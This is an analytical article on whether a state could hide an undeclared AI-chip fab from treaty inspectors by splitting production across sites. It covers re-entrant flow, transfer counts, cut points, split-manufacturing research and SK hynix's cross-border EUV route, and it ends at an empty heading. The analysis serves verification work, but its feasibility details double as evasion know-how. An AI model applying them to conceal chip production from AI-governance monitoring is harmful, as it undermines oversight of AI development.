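# Splitting chip production across several sites to avoid detection

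## How chips are made and why the steps share a building

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry dozens or hundreds of chips. Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit or monitor the production of AI chips. Such an agreement has to account for the possibility of an undeclared fab, which a state has not reported even though the agreement requires it. One proposed way to hide such a fab is to split the process steps among several ordinary-looking buildings and move half-made wafers between them, so that no single site looks like a chip factory. Whether this could work depends largely on why chipmakers choose to put nearly all of the steps under one roof.

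The case for monitoring chip production depends on AI chips coming from very few places. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book on AI risk, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors in AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through this supply chain to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find and can split a large training run between them. Inspectors would count the existing chips and then track new ones from the fab. An undeclared fab would make that count wrong, and it could keep producing uncounted chips for many years, much longer than the few years that a single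 AI chip is useful.

### From blank wafer to packaged chip

A fab usually buys its wafers from a supplier, which purifies silicon, grows it into a cylindrical crystal, slices the crystal and polishes the slices. NIST's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment for Modernization and Expansion of Existing Semiconductor Fabrication* (2024), a US government review of chip factories that seek subsidies, describes the next steps. The fab cleans the wafer and heats it in oxygen or water vapour to grow a thin film of silicon dioxide on the surface. Deposition machines then add more films of insulator or conductor. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the surface and leave a solid film. In sputtering, ions knock atoms off a block of metal and the atoms settle on the wafer.

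Lithography gives a film its pattern. A machine called a track spins a light-sensitive coating, photoresist, over the wafer. A scanner then projects ultraviolet light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a developer washes away the resist that the light has made soluble. Each pass prints one pattern and is called a mask layer. A plasma or chemical bath then etches away the film wherever the resist is gone, which transfers the pattern to the film.

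For some layers, an ion implanter then fires arsenic, phosphorus or boron into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab strips off the remaining resist and heats the wafer to activate the implanted atoms. Where the surface has become uneven, a polishing machine flattens it with a pad and a chemical slurry before the fab adds the next film.

Engineers divide this work into the front end of line (FEOL), in which the fab builds the transistors, and the back end of line (BEOL), in which it builds the metal wiring above them. The two use somewhat different equipment. In the process for an old nine-mask microprocessor, as charted by the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, many FEOL steps need ion implantation and no BEOL steps do. Wiring is a good part of the process because each metal layer requires at least two mask layers, one for the lines and one for the vertical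 connections between levels. An Intel process from the 2010s with 13 metal layers therefore required at least 26 mask layers for its wiring. Confusingly, the industry also calls all work on the whole wafer "front-end" manufacturing and everything after it "back-end".

A complete fab takes in blank wafers and sends out patterned ones. After the last metal layer, the fab seals the surface, and a machine touches fine probes to each chip to find the ones that work. The wafer then usually goes to another plant, which saws it into chips, mounts the good ones in protective packages and tests them again. TSMC's Arizona site produces finished wafers, and outside firms do the packaging, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024). TSMC also does advanced packaging itself, which AI chips need to join the processor to its memory, but it does this in separate plants. Tom's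 Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists 11 of them in Taiwan.

### Why each wafer goes round so many times

A wafer returns to the same kinds of machine for every mask layer, unlike a car on an assembly line, which passes each station once. Production engineers call this re-entrant flow. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (1988) studied a Hewlett-Packard research fab with 52 processing centres in *Empirical Evaluation of a Queueing Network Model for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication*. They explain that a wafer commonly goes back to the same lithography machine for each layer, and may return repeatedly to ion implanters and inspection stations. Fabs often dedicate a deposition machine or plasma etcher to a single operation, so a wafer may pass through that machine only once, though it will need others like it later. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026), a paper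 on factory scheduling, still treats each of a chip's dozens of layers as another trip through the whole line.

Cost is the main reason. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, estimated before TSMC's 3 nm process reached volume production that each wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures, and that a fab with ten EUV machines at $150 million apiece could handle only about 15,000 wafers a month. Each of those machines has to serve three or more layers on average. Giving every layer a machine of its own would take at least 30 of them. (Labels such as "3 nm" name generations of process, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

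The number of mask layers has climbed with each generation. Industry estimates from 2016 and 2017, collected by EmbeddedRelated, put a 28 nm chip at 40 to 50 and forecast 80 to 85 at 7 nm. Those forecasts assumed older lithography, which needs several masks to print one very fine pattern. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength and can often print the pattern in one pass. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV on ten or more layers and needs 81 masks in all, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. A blog post from the chip-design software company Cadence gives a slightly lower figure of about 75, read off a chart in TSMC's own paper, and cites an independent cost analyst's estimate of about 70. Cadence estimates that the count would have passed 100 without EUV. A fab that lacks EUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips, as some foundries did at 7 nm according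 to the Belgian research institute imec, but it has to put each wafer through the patterning steps more times.

Counts of individual steps vary far more, probably because people define a step differently. EmbeddedRelated quotes a 2021 figure from the US Semiconductor Industry Association of up to 1,400 steps per wafer. Tom's Hardware gives about 5,000 for modern fabs. Even 1,400 steps spread over 80 mask layers is 17 or 18 per layer.

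Cycle time, the time a wafer takes to go through production, increases with the number of mask layers. EmbeddedRelated's rule of thumb is one to two days per layer, or 80 to 160 days for a chip with 80 layers. The industry association's figures were about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) repeats these figures but warns that they do not measure fabs in 2026. SemiAnalysis gave about three months for TSMC's 5 nm process, and *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2 nm. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, promises 50 days, and 15 for urgent orders, by processing wafers one at a time at every step. Both figures are targets, since Rapidus plans mass production for 2027.

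Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting. Chen and colleagues estimated that a fairly complex chip of the 1980s needed about 120 hours in and around the machines but took 5 to 10 weeks to get through the fab. Wafers wait because owners want expensive machines to be busy nearly all the time, and machines that busy have queues in front of them.

### Lots, pods and clean air

Wafers move through the process in groups called lots, usually of 25. In a modern fab, each lot sits in a sealed plastic box called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the pods from machine to machine, or to a storage rack if the next machine is busy. This keeps the floor clear and spares people from carrying the heavy pods. A furnace may heat several lots at once, but a lithography scanner exposes one wafer at a time while the rest of the lot waits.

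A speck of dust too small to see can ruin a chip, so the whole building is designed to keep dust away from the wafers. NIST reports that most chip cleanrooms meet classes 4 to 6 of the international cleanroom standard, which allow between 352 and 35,200 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air. Powerful fans recirculate the air through fine filters. Operators also keep relative humidity steady at a level between 35 and 65 percent, install floors and furniture that drain static electricity, and control vapours from the equipment. The electrical and mechanical systems that support the cleanroom are in a basement below it, called the sub-fab. Testing finished wafers doesn't require such clean air and can take place in class 7 or 8.

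The cleanest air in a fab is inside the wafer pods (FOUPs) and the machines. A FOUP docks against a machine, its door opens into a filtered enclosure, and a robot arm lifts out the wafers, so they have little contact with the room's air. Cluster equipment goes further by combining several process chambers around a transfer module, which passes wafers between chambers without exposing them to air, as *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) explains. Fabs also surround wafers with nitrogen to keep off moisture and oxygen, and a modern fab can use up to 50,000 cubic metres of it an hour.

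### What the steps gain from one roof

Moves between steps need to be short because there are so many of them. If each of 1,400 steps needed a separate move, ten extra minutes per move would add almost ten days to the cycle time. Some steps also have to follow others promptly; Chen and colleagues mention that a wafer must go into deposition within a set time after cleaning.

Almost every process machine also needs some mix of very pure gases, ultrapure water, cooling, exhaust treatment and steady power, and one large plant can supply hundreds of machines. In Arizona, TSMC's three fabs are to share buildings, water, warehouses and staff, and two gas suppliers are building plants on the site to serve them. *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025) presents an imec model of chip production in which 40 to 50 percent of the electricity goes to infrastructure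 and utilities rather than the process machines. Anyone who divided a fab would have to build smaller versions of many of these systems at each site, including backup power, since a brief dip in voltage can spoil the wafers in process.

Measurement ties the steps together even more closely. Inspection machines check the wafer throughout the process, and the result often determines what happens to it next. If the pattern in the photoresist is out of line, the fab can strip the resist and print again, which Chen and colleagues describe as the most common and important kind of rework. The fab cannot do this once the etcher has cut the pattern into the film, so it has to measure nearly every layer between the scanner and the etcher. It also has to measure quickly if it is to correct a drifting machine before more lots go through it.

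Engineers also need to be close to the machines. A fault that appears at one step may have begun dozens of steps earlier, and tracing it means comparing wafers and machine records from both steps. Chen and colleagues found that adjusting the process often took machines out of use for longer than breakdowns did. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in Hsinchu, near its main research centre, and runs a programme that brings research and factory staff together so that fixes spread quickly.

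Tom's Hardware describes a central control system that gives TSMC's large fabs common recipes and machine settings, so the company can shift production between them. This is good evidence that distant sites can share knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can split a single process, because each of those fabs can take a wafer from start to finish and measure errors along the way.

### What a complete fab looks like from outside

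All this equipment makes for a distinctive site. Other industries have large buildings or heavy power use, but few plants combine all of the following:

- A very large building with an unusual share of clean space. Each memory fab that Micron plans at Clay, New York, will cover 1.2 million square feet (about 110,000 square metres), half of it cleanroom, according to the construction-news service ConstructConnect.
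- High and steady power demand. NIST expects each TSMC fab in Arizona to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day at full production, an average of about 119 megawatts.
- Heavy water use and discharge. The first Arizona fab needs 4.75 million gallons (18 million litres) of city water a day and returns about four-fifths of it as wastewater.
- Gas plants, chemical stores, a hazardous-waste building and a central utility plant close to the fab itself.
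- Treatment systems for acids, ammonia and fluoride in the wastewater, and for fluorinated gases in the exhaust.
- Purchases of hundreds of specialised machines, including lithography scanners that very few companies can supply.
- A large skilled workforce, about 3,250 people for the three Arizona fabs.

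## Where the process can be divided

Chip production can be divided among several sites in two basic ways. A stage split divides the steps by sequence, so that one site does the early part of the process and another the later part. A step-type split divides them by kind of work, so that one site does all the lithography, another all the etching, and so on. The choice of split largely determines how many times each lot of wafers must move from one site to another. This number of inter-site transfers, N, ranges from one to several hundred.

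### A running example

The costs of splitting are easier to compare on a single imaginary plant. Its figures are assumptions and describe no real fab:

- It starts 5,000 wafers a month in lots of 25, which makes 200 lots a month.
- Its process has 70 mask layers.
- Its cycle time is 90 days when the whole process takes place at one site.
- Each chip has an area of 8 square centimetres, close to the most that a scanner can print in one exposure.

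About 65 such chips fit on a 300 mm wafer, the usual wafer size for advanced chips. The plant would therefore make up to 325,000 chips a month, including defective ones. This is still small by industry standards. SEMI, the chip-equipment makers' trade association, describes a very large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and has more than 5,000 pieces of equipment.

Ninety days is about 1.3 days per mask layer, which is within the average of 1 to 1.5 days given in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. The best fabs take 0.8 days per layer. The very large fab that SEMI describes takes four months on average, so 90 days is realistic but a little quick for an advanced chip.

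The example's seventy layers is also on the low side. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* assumes about 60 masks for TSMC's 16 nm process, 80 to 85 at 10 nm, 90 to 95 at 7 nm and, because of EUV, only 75 to 80 at 5 nm. Semiconductor Engineering gives only 60 at 10 nm. Cadence cites an estimate of about 70 for TSMC's 5 nm process, which is the closest match to the example.

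Those 5 nm figures all assume EUV machines, which an undeclared fab might well lack. AnandTech puts a 5 nm process without EUV at more than 110 masks. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has come close to making 5 nm-class chips without EUV, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an analysis of a Huawei phone processor. The example therefore probably makes splitting a fab look easier than it would be, because each extra mask layer adds transfers if lithography has its own site.

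### Counting the transfers

In a stage split, every site after the first adds one transfer, however many steps each stage contains. Sending finished wafers to a separate packaging plant, as the industry routinely does, gives an N of 1. Building the transistors (FEOL) at one site and the wiring (BEOL) at another also gives an N of 1. A split into three stages, such as transistors, fine lower wiring and coarse upper wiring, gives an N of 2.

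In a step-type split, a lot goes to the specialised site each time it needs that kind of work and then returns, so N is twice the number of visits. Lithography takes one visit per mask layer. *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017) describes linked machines that do everything from coating to baking, so the lot doesn't need to leave between those steps. A chip with 70 mask layers therefore needs 70 visits, and N is about 140.

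Printing mistakes hardly change this figure. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) presents a public computer model of a fab, built with a co-author from Intel to be realistic in scale. In the model, about a third of lithography operations each need repeating for between 0.5 and 2 percent of lots. A lithography site that could measure its own wafers and strip bad resist would need no extra transfers for these repeats. Even if the lot had to travel back each time, they would add less than one transfer per lot on average.

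Separating a less common kind of work would take fewer trips. For instance, the wiring layers generally need no ion implantation, so a site that did only implantation would have an N below 140. This split would also leave nearly all of the fab in one place.

If every kind of step had its own site, N, the number of transfers between sites, would run into the hundreds. The fab model of Hassoun and colleagues has 11 work areas, three of which only measure and inspect. One of its two products takes 632 steps over 44 mask layers and the other takes 374 over 30, or 12 to 14 steps per layer. At that rate, a chip with 70 mask layers would need roughly 870 to 1,000 steps. N would be somewhat lower than the number of steps because some consecutive steps happen in the same area. But even if each layer needed only deposition, lithography, etching and cleaning, there would be four transfers per layer,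 or 280 in all.

Records from a working factory suggest a similar scale. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) analyses 22 lots that went through a Seagate plant in the summer of 2025. The median route had 646 steps, but the data set had only 57 kinds of step, so the lots kept going back to the same operations.

| Division | Kind of split | N in the example |
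|---|---|---|
| Packaging elsewhere | Stage | 1 |
| FEOL and BEOL apart | Stage | 1 |
| Three successive stages | Stage | 2 |
| All lithography at its own site | Step-type | About 140 |
| Every kind of step apart | Step-type | Hundreds, probably 300 to 1,000 |

A fab without EUV would do worse on the last two rows, especially the last. To print very fine lines with older scanners, fabs often expose the wafer once and then multiply the lines by depositing and etching extra films around them. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering estimates that one such sequence, with three further masks to cut the lines to length, could take 60 operations, only four of which are exposures. Moving only lithography to a separate site would therefore require eight transfers for the sequence, while giving every kind of step its own site could require dozens.

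Dividing a fab to hide it involves a trade-off, because a split that needs few transfers between sites leaves each site looking like a fab. A stage split with an N of 1 needs only 200 transfers a month in the example, or about seven a day. But every layer goes through the same kinds of machine, so each stage still needs lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning, and each site still resembles a fab. The sites also can't share machines. Hassoun and colleagues put at least two machines in every group so that one breakdown doesn't stop the line, and a second site would need its own pair of each kind it uses.

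A step-type split makes each site less like a fab, since a building full of etchers has no scanners, but it requires much more traffic between sites. With lithography at its own site, the example plant would need 28,000 transfers a month, or more than 900 a day. Adding sites doesn't reduce this traffic. Even with only two sites, separating lithography from everything else gives an N of 140, compared with 1 for a stage split.

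### Where a cut can fall

Much of the published engineering work on dividing the process in two comes from research on split manufacturing, a security technique for chip designers who don't trust the company that makes their chips. One company builds the transistors and a second adds the wiring, so the first never sees the complete circuit. The purpose is different from hiding a fab, but the wafers have to meet the same physical conditions, and several groups have made working chips this way. The researchers use "FEOL" loosely, often including the lowest few metal layers, which the first company also makes because they have some of the finest patterns on the chip.

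Engineers number the metal layers upwards from the transistors as M1, M2 and so on. Short vertical plugs called vias connect each layer to the next. In dual damascene, which imec calls the workhorse process for chip wiring, the fab deposits a film of insulator and etches holes for the vias and trenches for the metal lines above them. It then fills both with copper at once.

The process restricts where a stage split can fall. Perez and Pagliarini (2020) explain in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that the same site has to make a via and the metal line above it, because it fills them together. The first site must therefore stop at a completed metal layer. If it stops after M3, the second site begins with the vias on M3 and the M4 lines above them.

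This rule may loosen in the newest processes. SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, expects that wiring with a pitch (the width of one line plus the gap beside it) of 18 to 21 nm will need vias of a different metal, such as ruthenium or tungsten, in the most critical layers. A fab that filled the vias separately could in principle stop between a via and its line. But these are the finest layers on the chip, where handing the work over to another site is hardest.

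Dual damascene does not rule out a second split at a higher layer. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) states that an ordinary, unstacked chip can be split into only two parts. This seems to describe the schemes that security researchers have studied, which need only two companies, rather than a physical limit.

Cuts among the transistor steps have a different restriction, because many pairs of steps have a queue-time limit, the longest a wafer can wait between them before it is harmed. *Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models* (Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues, 2020) describes a fab model with ten products, each with a route of 242 to 583 steps that includes between 12 and 42 stretches with such a limit. A stage split needs only one or two cuts, which can be made outside them. A step-type split needs a cut wherever the kind of work changes,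 so some of its transfers would almost certainly fall inside these stretches.

**Alignment.** Each new pattern has to line up with the one below it. The scanner aligns it using marks that earlier steps left in the wafer, so the second site's scanners must be able to read the first site's marks and print accurately to them. This is difficult because no two scanners distort the image in exactly the same way. Some fabs therefore tie a lot to one machine for its most critical layers. The model of Hassoun and colleagues includes three groups of lithography operations in which the scanner that prints the first layer must print the rest. A stage split in the middle of such a group would force a change of scanner. A step-type split is easier in this respect, though in few others, because all lithography happens at one site and the lot can always go back to the same machine.

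**Design rules.** Every process comes with a list of minimum widths, spacings and margins that a chip's design must respect. At the cut, the two sites' lists have to fit together. In particular, the second site's vias have to land on the first site's metal lines, with a margin of metal on both sides in case the alignment is slightly off. Perez and Pagliarini give this condition as an inequality, which in simpler symbols is:

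W ≥ V + 2E

W is the narrowest line that the first site makes in its top metal layer. V is the narrowest via that the second site can make, and E is the smallest margin (enclosure) that the second site needs on each side of the via.

*Concerted Wire Lifting* (Patnaik, Knechtel and colleagues, 2018) lists the pitches of a 45 nm process as 140 nm for M2 and M3, 280 nm for M4 to M6, and 800 nm for M7 and M8. If the lines and gaps are equally wide, W is 70 nm at M3, 140 nm at M6 and 400 nm at M8. Suppose the second site has older machines that make vias 100 nm wide and need a 15 nm margin, so V + 2E is 130 nm. The site cannot take over after M3, where the lines are too narrow, but it can take over after M6 with 10 nm to spare, or after M8 with 270 nm to spare.

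To take over after M3, the second site would need vias of about 50 nm with a 10 nm margin on each side, which adds up to exactly the 70 nm available. If worse alignment between the two sites raised each margin by even 5 nm, the total would be 80 nm and the process could not be split there. Advanced chips leave even less room. imec mentions pitches as tight as 40 nm in the lowest metal layers, which means lines about 20 nm wide. A 12 nm via on such a line has 4 nm to spare on each side.

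Satisfying the inequality isn't always enough because, as Perez and Pagliarini point out, modern rules also depend on the via's shape and how close it is to the end of a line. Designers can work around some mismatches, for example by widening the metal under each via, but this takes up space on the chip. If the two processes are very different, routing the wires may be impossible. A low cut can also run through standard circuit blocks. On-chip memories typically use four or five metal layers, so a designer would have to redraw them for a cut after M3.

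Patnaik, Knechtel and colleagues suggest cutting just before the pitch increases, which in the 45 nm process means after M3, M6 or M8. The second site then has to make only the coarser wiring, but it is still expensive. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022) illustrates the cost for a 45 nm chip with two existing fabs. The one suited to a cut after M3 cost $1.4 billion, and the one suited to a cut after M6 cost $1.3 billion. A packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million.

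Raising the cut therefore saves little at the second site and leaves more of the process at the first. If wiring takes 26 of the example's 70 mask layers, two for each of 13 metal layers, a cut after M3 leaves 50 at the first site and moves 20 to the second. A cut after M6 leaves 56 and moves 14. In both cases the first site does most of the work and makes all of the transistors.

A government that built both sites itself could avoid most of the design-rule problem by installing the same process at each. The inequality matters mainly if it wants to reuse an older fab for the wiring, which would be cheaper and perhaps less conspicuous. Alignment would be a problem either way. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) says that the only change to the supply chain is preparing the FEOL wafers and shipping them to the second site. *A New Paradigm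 in Split Manufacturing*, however, lists protecting incomplete wafers and aligning later layers among the complications that make packaging-based methods more attractive.

### Making two wafers and bonding them together

Two sites can also divide production without sending half-made wafers anywhere. Each makes a complete wafer, with its own transistors and wiring, and a machine then turns one over and bonds it to the other so that their top metal layers touch. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, call this face-to-face stacking, one of four kinds of 3D integration they describe. The monolithic kind does not help to divide the work, because one layer of transistors is built directly on top of another and the wafer still goes through the steps in sequence.

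Bonding adds more steps. According to *Is 3D chip technology the next growth engine for performance improvement?* (2024), all the methods involve thinning the silicon, aligning the wafers, bonding them and making vertical connections. The maker can test each layer before bonding, which improves the yield. But aligning whole wafers is difficult, and the heat and pressure of some bonding methods can make the chips less reliable.

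*Best of Both Worlds* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version for split manufacturing in which both wafers go to a third site, which adds some wiring to one and bonds the other on top. Each lot then needs one transfer before packaging. If one of the two makers did the bonding, only the other maker's lots would need a transfer. The design rules of the two sites matter less than in an ordinary stage split because the wafers meet only at the top metal layers, where the features are relatively large.

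The main drawback is that both makers must be able to build transistors and wiring, and an old fab can contribute very little. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues tried dividing a circuit between a 45 nm process and a 180 nm one. The older process needs about 12 times as much area for the same logic, and the two chips must have the same outline to be stacked. The old chip can therefore hold only about one gate (a basic logic circuit) for every 12 on the new chip, which is consistent with the limit they report of about 8 percent of the gates. The slower chip also largely determines the speed and power use of the whole stack.

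Other designs put all the transistors on one wafer and only wiring on the other. Perez and Pagliarini describe a version that connects the two with metal pillars through the silicon. The second site then makes no transistors and can start from its own blank wafers, but the first site still has to make every transistor. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu note that early schemes of this kind had considerable layout overhead.

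Face-to-face bonding has another weakness for an undeclared fab. If the example's 8 square centimetre chip became a stack of two 4 square centimetre chips, each site would be a complete fab of half the original size, processing roughly 2,500 wafers a month. Two ordinary fabs of that size could make about as many 8 square centimetre chips without bonding or transfers between sites, although the larger chips would be more likely to contain a defect.

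## Cases in which wafers already move between buildings or companies

Chipmakers already move wafers between sites for commercial, legal or security reasons. These cases show which ways of dividing production work in practice, though none was an attempt to hide a fab. Most involve a single transfer late in the process, or buildings so close together that they can operate as one fab. The main exception is a memory plant in China that reportedly sends its wafers to South Korea and back for one kind of step.

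### Finished wafers and bonded wafers

The most common transfer is of finished wafers to a packaging plant, which may be abroad. TSMC sends some wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *첨단은 한국, 범용은 해외…국경 넘는 반도체 웨이퍼*. Samsung is considering whether to make ordinary memory wafers in South Korea and package them in China and Vietnam. Its Korean rival SK hynix has run a packaging plant in Chongqing, China, since 2014, according to the market-research firm TrendForce.

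SK hynix also plans to send wafers from Korea to the United States. In August 2026 it broke ground in Indiana on a plant that will package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. *Why SK hynix's 'Made in USA' HBM starts in Korea* (Moon, 2026) quotes the chief executive's promise that the plant will deliver the first HBM made in America.

Freight costs are not a major obstacle to moving wafers between sites. A standard 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a lot of 25 weighs a little over 3 kilograms. At Korean Air's average international cargo rate for the first nine months of 2026, which was 5,038 won per kilogram, flying the bare wafers costs about 16,000 won, or a little over ten US dollars. Protective packing adds weight, but even ten times that sum would be very little compared with the price of advanced chips.

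Shipments of finished wafers to packaging plants are weak evidence that half-made wafers can travel as easily. A finished wafer already has a sealed surface, and the packaging plant does not have to print fine new layers on it.

Flash memory makers such as YMTC in China and Kioxia in Japan build the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bond the two face to face. This method suits memory unusually well because the repetitive cells are easy to separate from the circuits that control them, while an AI processor has no such natural division.

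### Trusted Integrated Chips

Split manufacturing requires a harder transfer, in the middle of the process. A US research programme called Trusted Integrated Chips tried it, starting in 2011, with funding from IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence. The largest manufacturers of advanced chips were mostly abroad, and the intelligence agencies wanted to use them without exposing their own designs or risking malicious additions to the circuits. Perez and Pagliarini trace the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities pitched to DARPA, the US defence research agency, around 2006.

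In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, Polla (2011) presented possible contractors with a plan to split production between two plants. A leading foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, would build the transistors and perhaps the first one or two metal layers, and a secure American plant would add the remaining wiring. The work would take four years, starting with a conservative 130 nm process and ending at 22 nm, with two rounds of test chips in each of three phases. The example targets for circuit density rose from more than 50 percent in the first phase to 100 percent in the last, presumably compared with a chip made entirely at one plant.

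The foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and the American plant 1 to 8. In the running example, a cut after the first or second metal layer would leave 22 to 24 of the 70 mask layers, about a third, for the second site. Polla warned that the lowest metal layers need as capable a fab as the transistors do, so a cut this low requires two advanced fabs.

Several groups have made working chips by splitting production across sites. Perez and Pagliarini cite three papers that report a fault rate of about zero and a performance loss of about 5 percent.

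Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe one experiment most fully, in which they made two kinds of circuit in a 130 nm process. GlobalFoundries in Singapore did the early manufacturing steps and IBM in Burlington, Vermont, did the rest. GlobalFoundries also made comparison chips from start to finish. One circuit was a one-kilobit memory for image processing. In measurements of ten chips, the split version reached the same clock speed as the comparison version. It also used 25 percent less area and 12 percent less power, but only because the researchers had given it a better memory design. The other circuit was a digital-to-analogue converter, and any difference between its two versions was within measurement noise.

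A later 65 nm chip was an FPGA, whose logic a user can reconfigure after manufacture. It came from a group whose publication list, *Asynchronous VLSI and Architecture*, includes split-foundry papers from 2013 and 2015. The group also simulated ways to disguise a circuit so that the first foundry would not recognize it. These made an adder, a basic arithmetic circuit, 55 to 65 percent larger and 5 to 14 percent slower. A government that owned both sites could leave out the disguise and avoid the added size and delay.

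The near-zero fault rate is good evidence that two companies can line up and connect their layers, but much weaker evidence about yield, the share of chips that work. Ten chips are too few to measure yield. Even if all ten work, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate all ten would still work about 5 percent of the time.

Small circuits also conceal damage that would ruin a large chip. In a common simple model, the share of chips that escape a fatal defect is:

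Y = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Suppose that moving wafers between sites adds 0.5 defects per square centimetre. If each chip were a test circuit of 0.05 square centimetres, about 2.5 percent of the chips that otherwise worked would fail, which would probably not show up in a sample of ten. For the running example's chip, which is 8 square centimetres, about 98 percent would fail. The added defect density and the size of the test circuit are assumptions, but the comparison shows why results from small test chips don't carry over to large AI chips.

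Results at 130 nm and 65 nm also do not carry over easily to advanced processes. Both generations date from the 2000s, and their much wider lines leave more room for alignment error.

The industry did not adopt the method. A designer would have to find two foundries that had compatible processes and were willing to work together. Designers also buy many of their circuit blocks ready-made. Perez and Pagliarini doubt that vendors will soon offer blocks that a designer can split between foundries.

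The security benefit is uncertain too. Layout software tends to place connected circuits close together, so someone at the first foundry can often guess where the missing wires go. Some researchers reconstructed almost the whole circuit this way, while others had little success.

Despite these problems, *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs* (Nigussie, 2023), a US Army Research Laboratory report, calls split fabrication the most promising way to prevent reverse engineering. Part of its analysis covers chips that manufacturers make separately and then stack.

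Most of the reasons for industry's lack of interest would matter little to a government hiding a fab, because it could order its two sites to cooperate and let both see the whole design. Alignment and cleanliness would still be problems, and the programme's experience with older chip generations is only limited evidence that they could be solved.

### A distant split in memory production

SK hynix appears to split production by step type between distant sites, at an advanced node and on a very large scale. Its fab in Wuxi, near Shanghai, makes DRAM, the main working memory of computers and the kind of chip stacked to make HBM. In January 2026 the Korean newspaper ETNews, in an article reposted by SemiWiki (2026), reported that the company had finished converting the plant to its 1a process, the fourth generation of 10 nm-class DRAM. This process requires EUV lithography, but export restrictions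 keep EUV machines out of China. According to ETNews, SK hynix therefore does the EUV work in Korea and the rest in Wuxi.

The planned route had become public two years earlier. TrendForce's *Increasing HBM Capacity to Sustain Market Share* (2024), citing a Korean newspaper, described wafers that would start in Wuxi, go to SK hynix's plant in Icheon for EUV and return to Wuxi for the remaining steps. The two cities are roughly 900 kilometres apart, with the Yellow Sea between them. SK hynix had used a similar approach after a fire at Wuxi in 2013.

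The route is practical partly because this kind of DRAM needs little EUV. *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, from the reverse-engineering firm TechInsights, identifies EUV patterns in the first metal layer and in the landing pads, which are small contacts beneath the capacitors that store the data. If one exposure prints both, each lot visits Icheon once and N is 2. If they need separate visits, N is 4.

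Even so, the total traffic would be substantial. ETNews reports that Wuxi can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, with about 90 percent on the 1a process. Those 1a wafers make up roughly 6,500 to 6,800 lots a month. With an N of 2, SK hynix would make 13,000 to 14,000 inter-site transfers a month, or about 450 a day. The small plant in the running example would need 28,000 transfers a month if all its lithography were at a separate site.

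The two figures differ by only a factor of two, but a Wuxi lot makes two trips, while a lot in the example makes 140. A company can handle a large total by putting many lots on one aircraft, but each wafer still has to make the same number of trips.

The conversion of SK hynix's Wuxi fab to 1a DRAM is better documented than the wafers' route. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) and DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix reportedly completes 1a DRAM upgrade at Wuxi plant in China* also reported the conversion. Investment at Wuxi doubled to 581 billion won in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026), which draws on SK hynix's business report.

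The route through Icheon probably exists, because it fits the export ban, the EUV patterns in the 1a chip and the two newspaper accounts. However, the company would not confirm its plans for the Wuxi plant in 2024, and it could conceivably have developed a version of 1a for that plant that replaces EUV with several passes through older scanners.

Neither newspaper account gives the exact steps at which the wafers leave and return. SK hynix could choose to ship the wafers when they are fairly stable, because Icheon is a complete fab that could also do the steps just before or after the exposure. A site that did only lithography would not have that choice.

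An AI processor would need many more trips. If an owner moved only the EUV exposures to another site, N would be at least 20 for TSMC's 5 nm process and 60 to 70 at 3 nm. SK hynix also accepted extra complexity and shipping costs, and the conversion took two years even though the company already had working fabs at both sites.

The arrangement also doesn't make Wuxi any less conspicuous, because the plant still does all the other lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning for at least 162,000 wafers a month on this process alone. But the case does show that distance alone doesn't prevent a company from splitting the process partway through, so inspectors can't conclude from a site's lack of EUV machines that its wafers never receive EUV exposures.

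### Adjoining fabs in China

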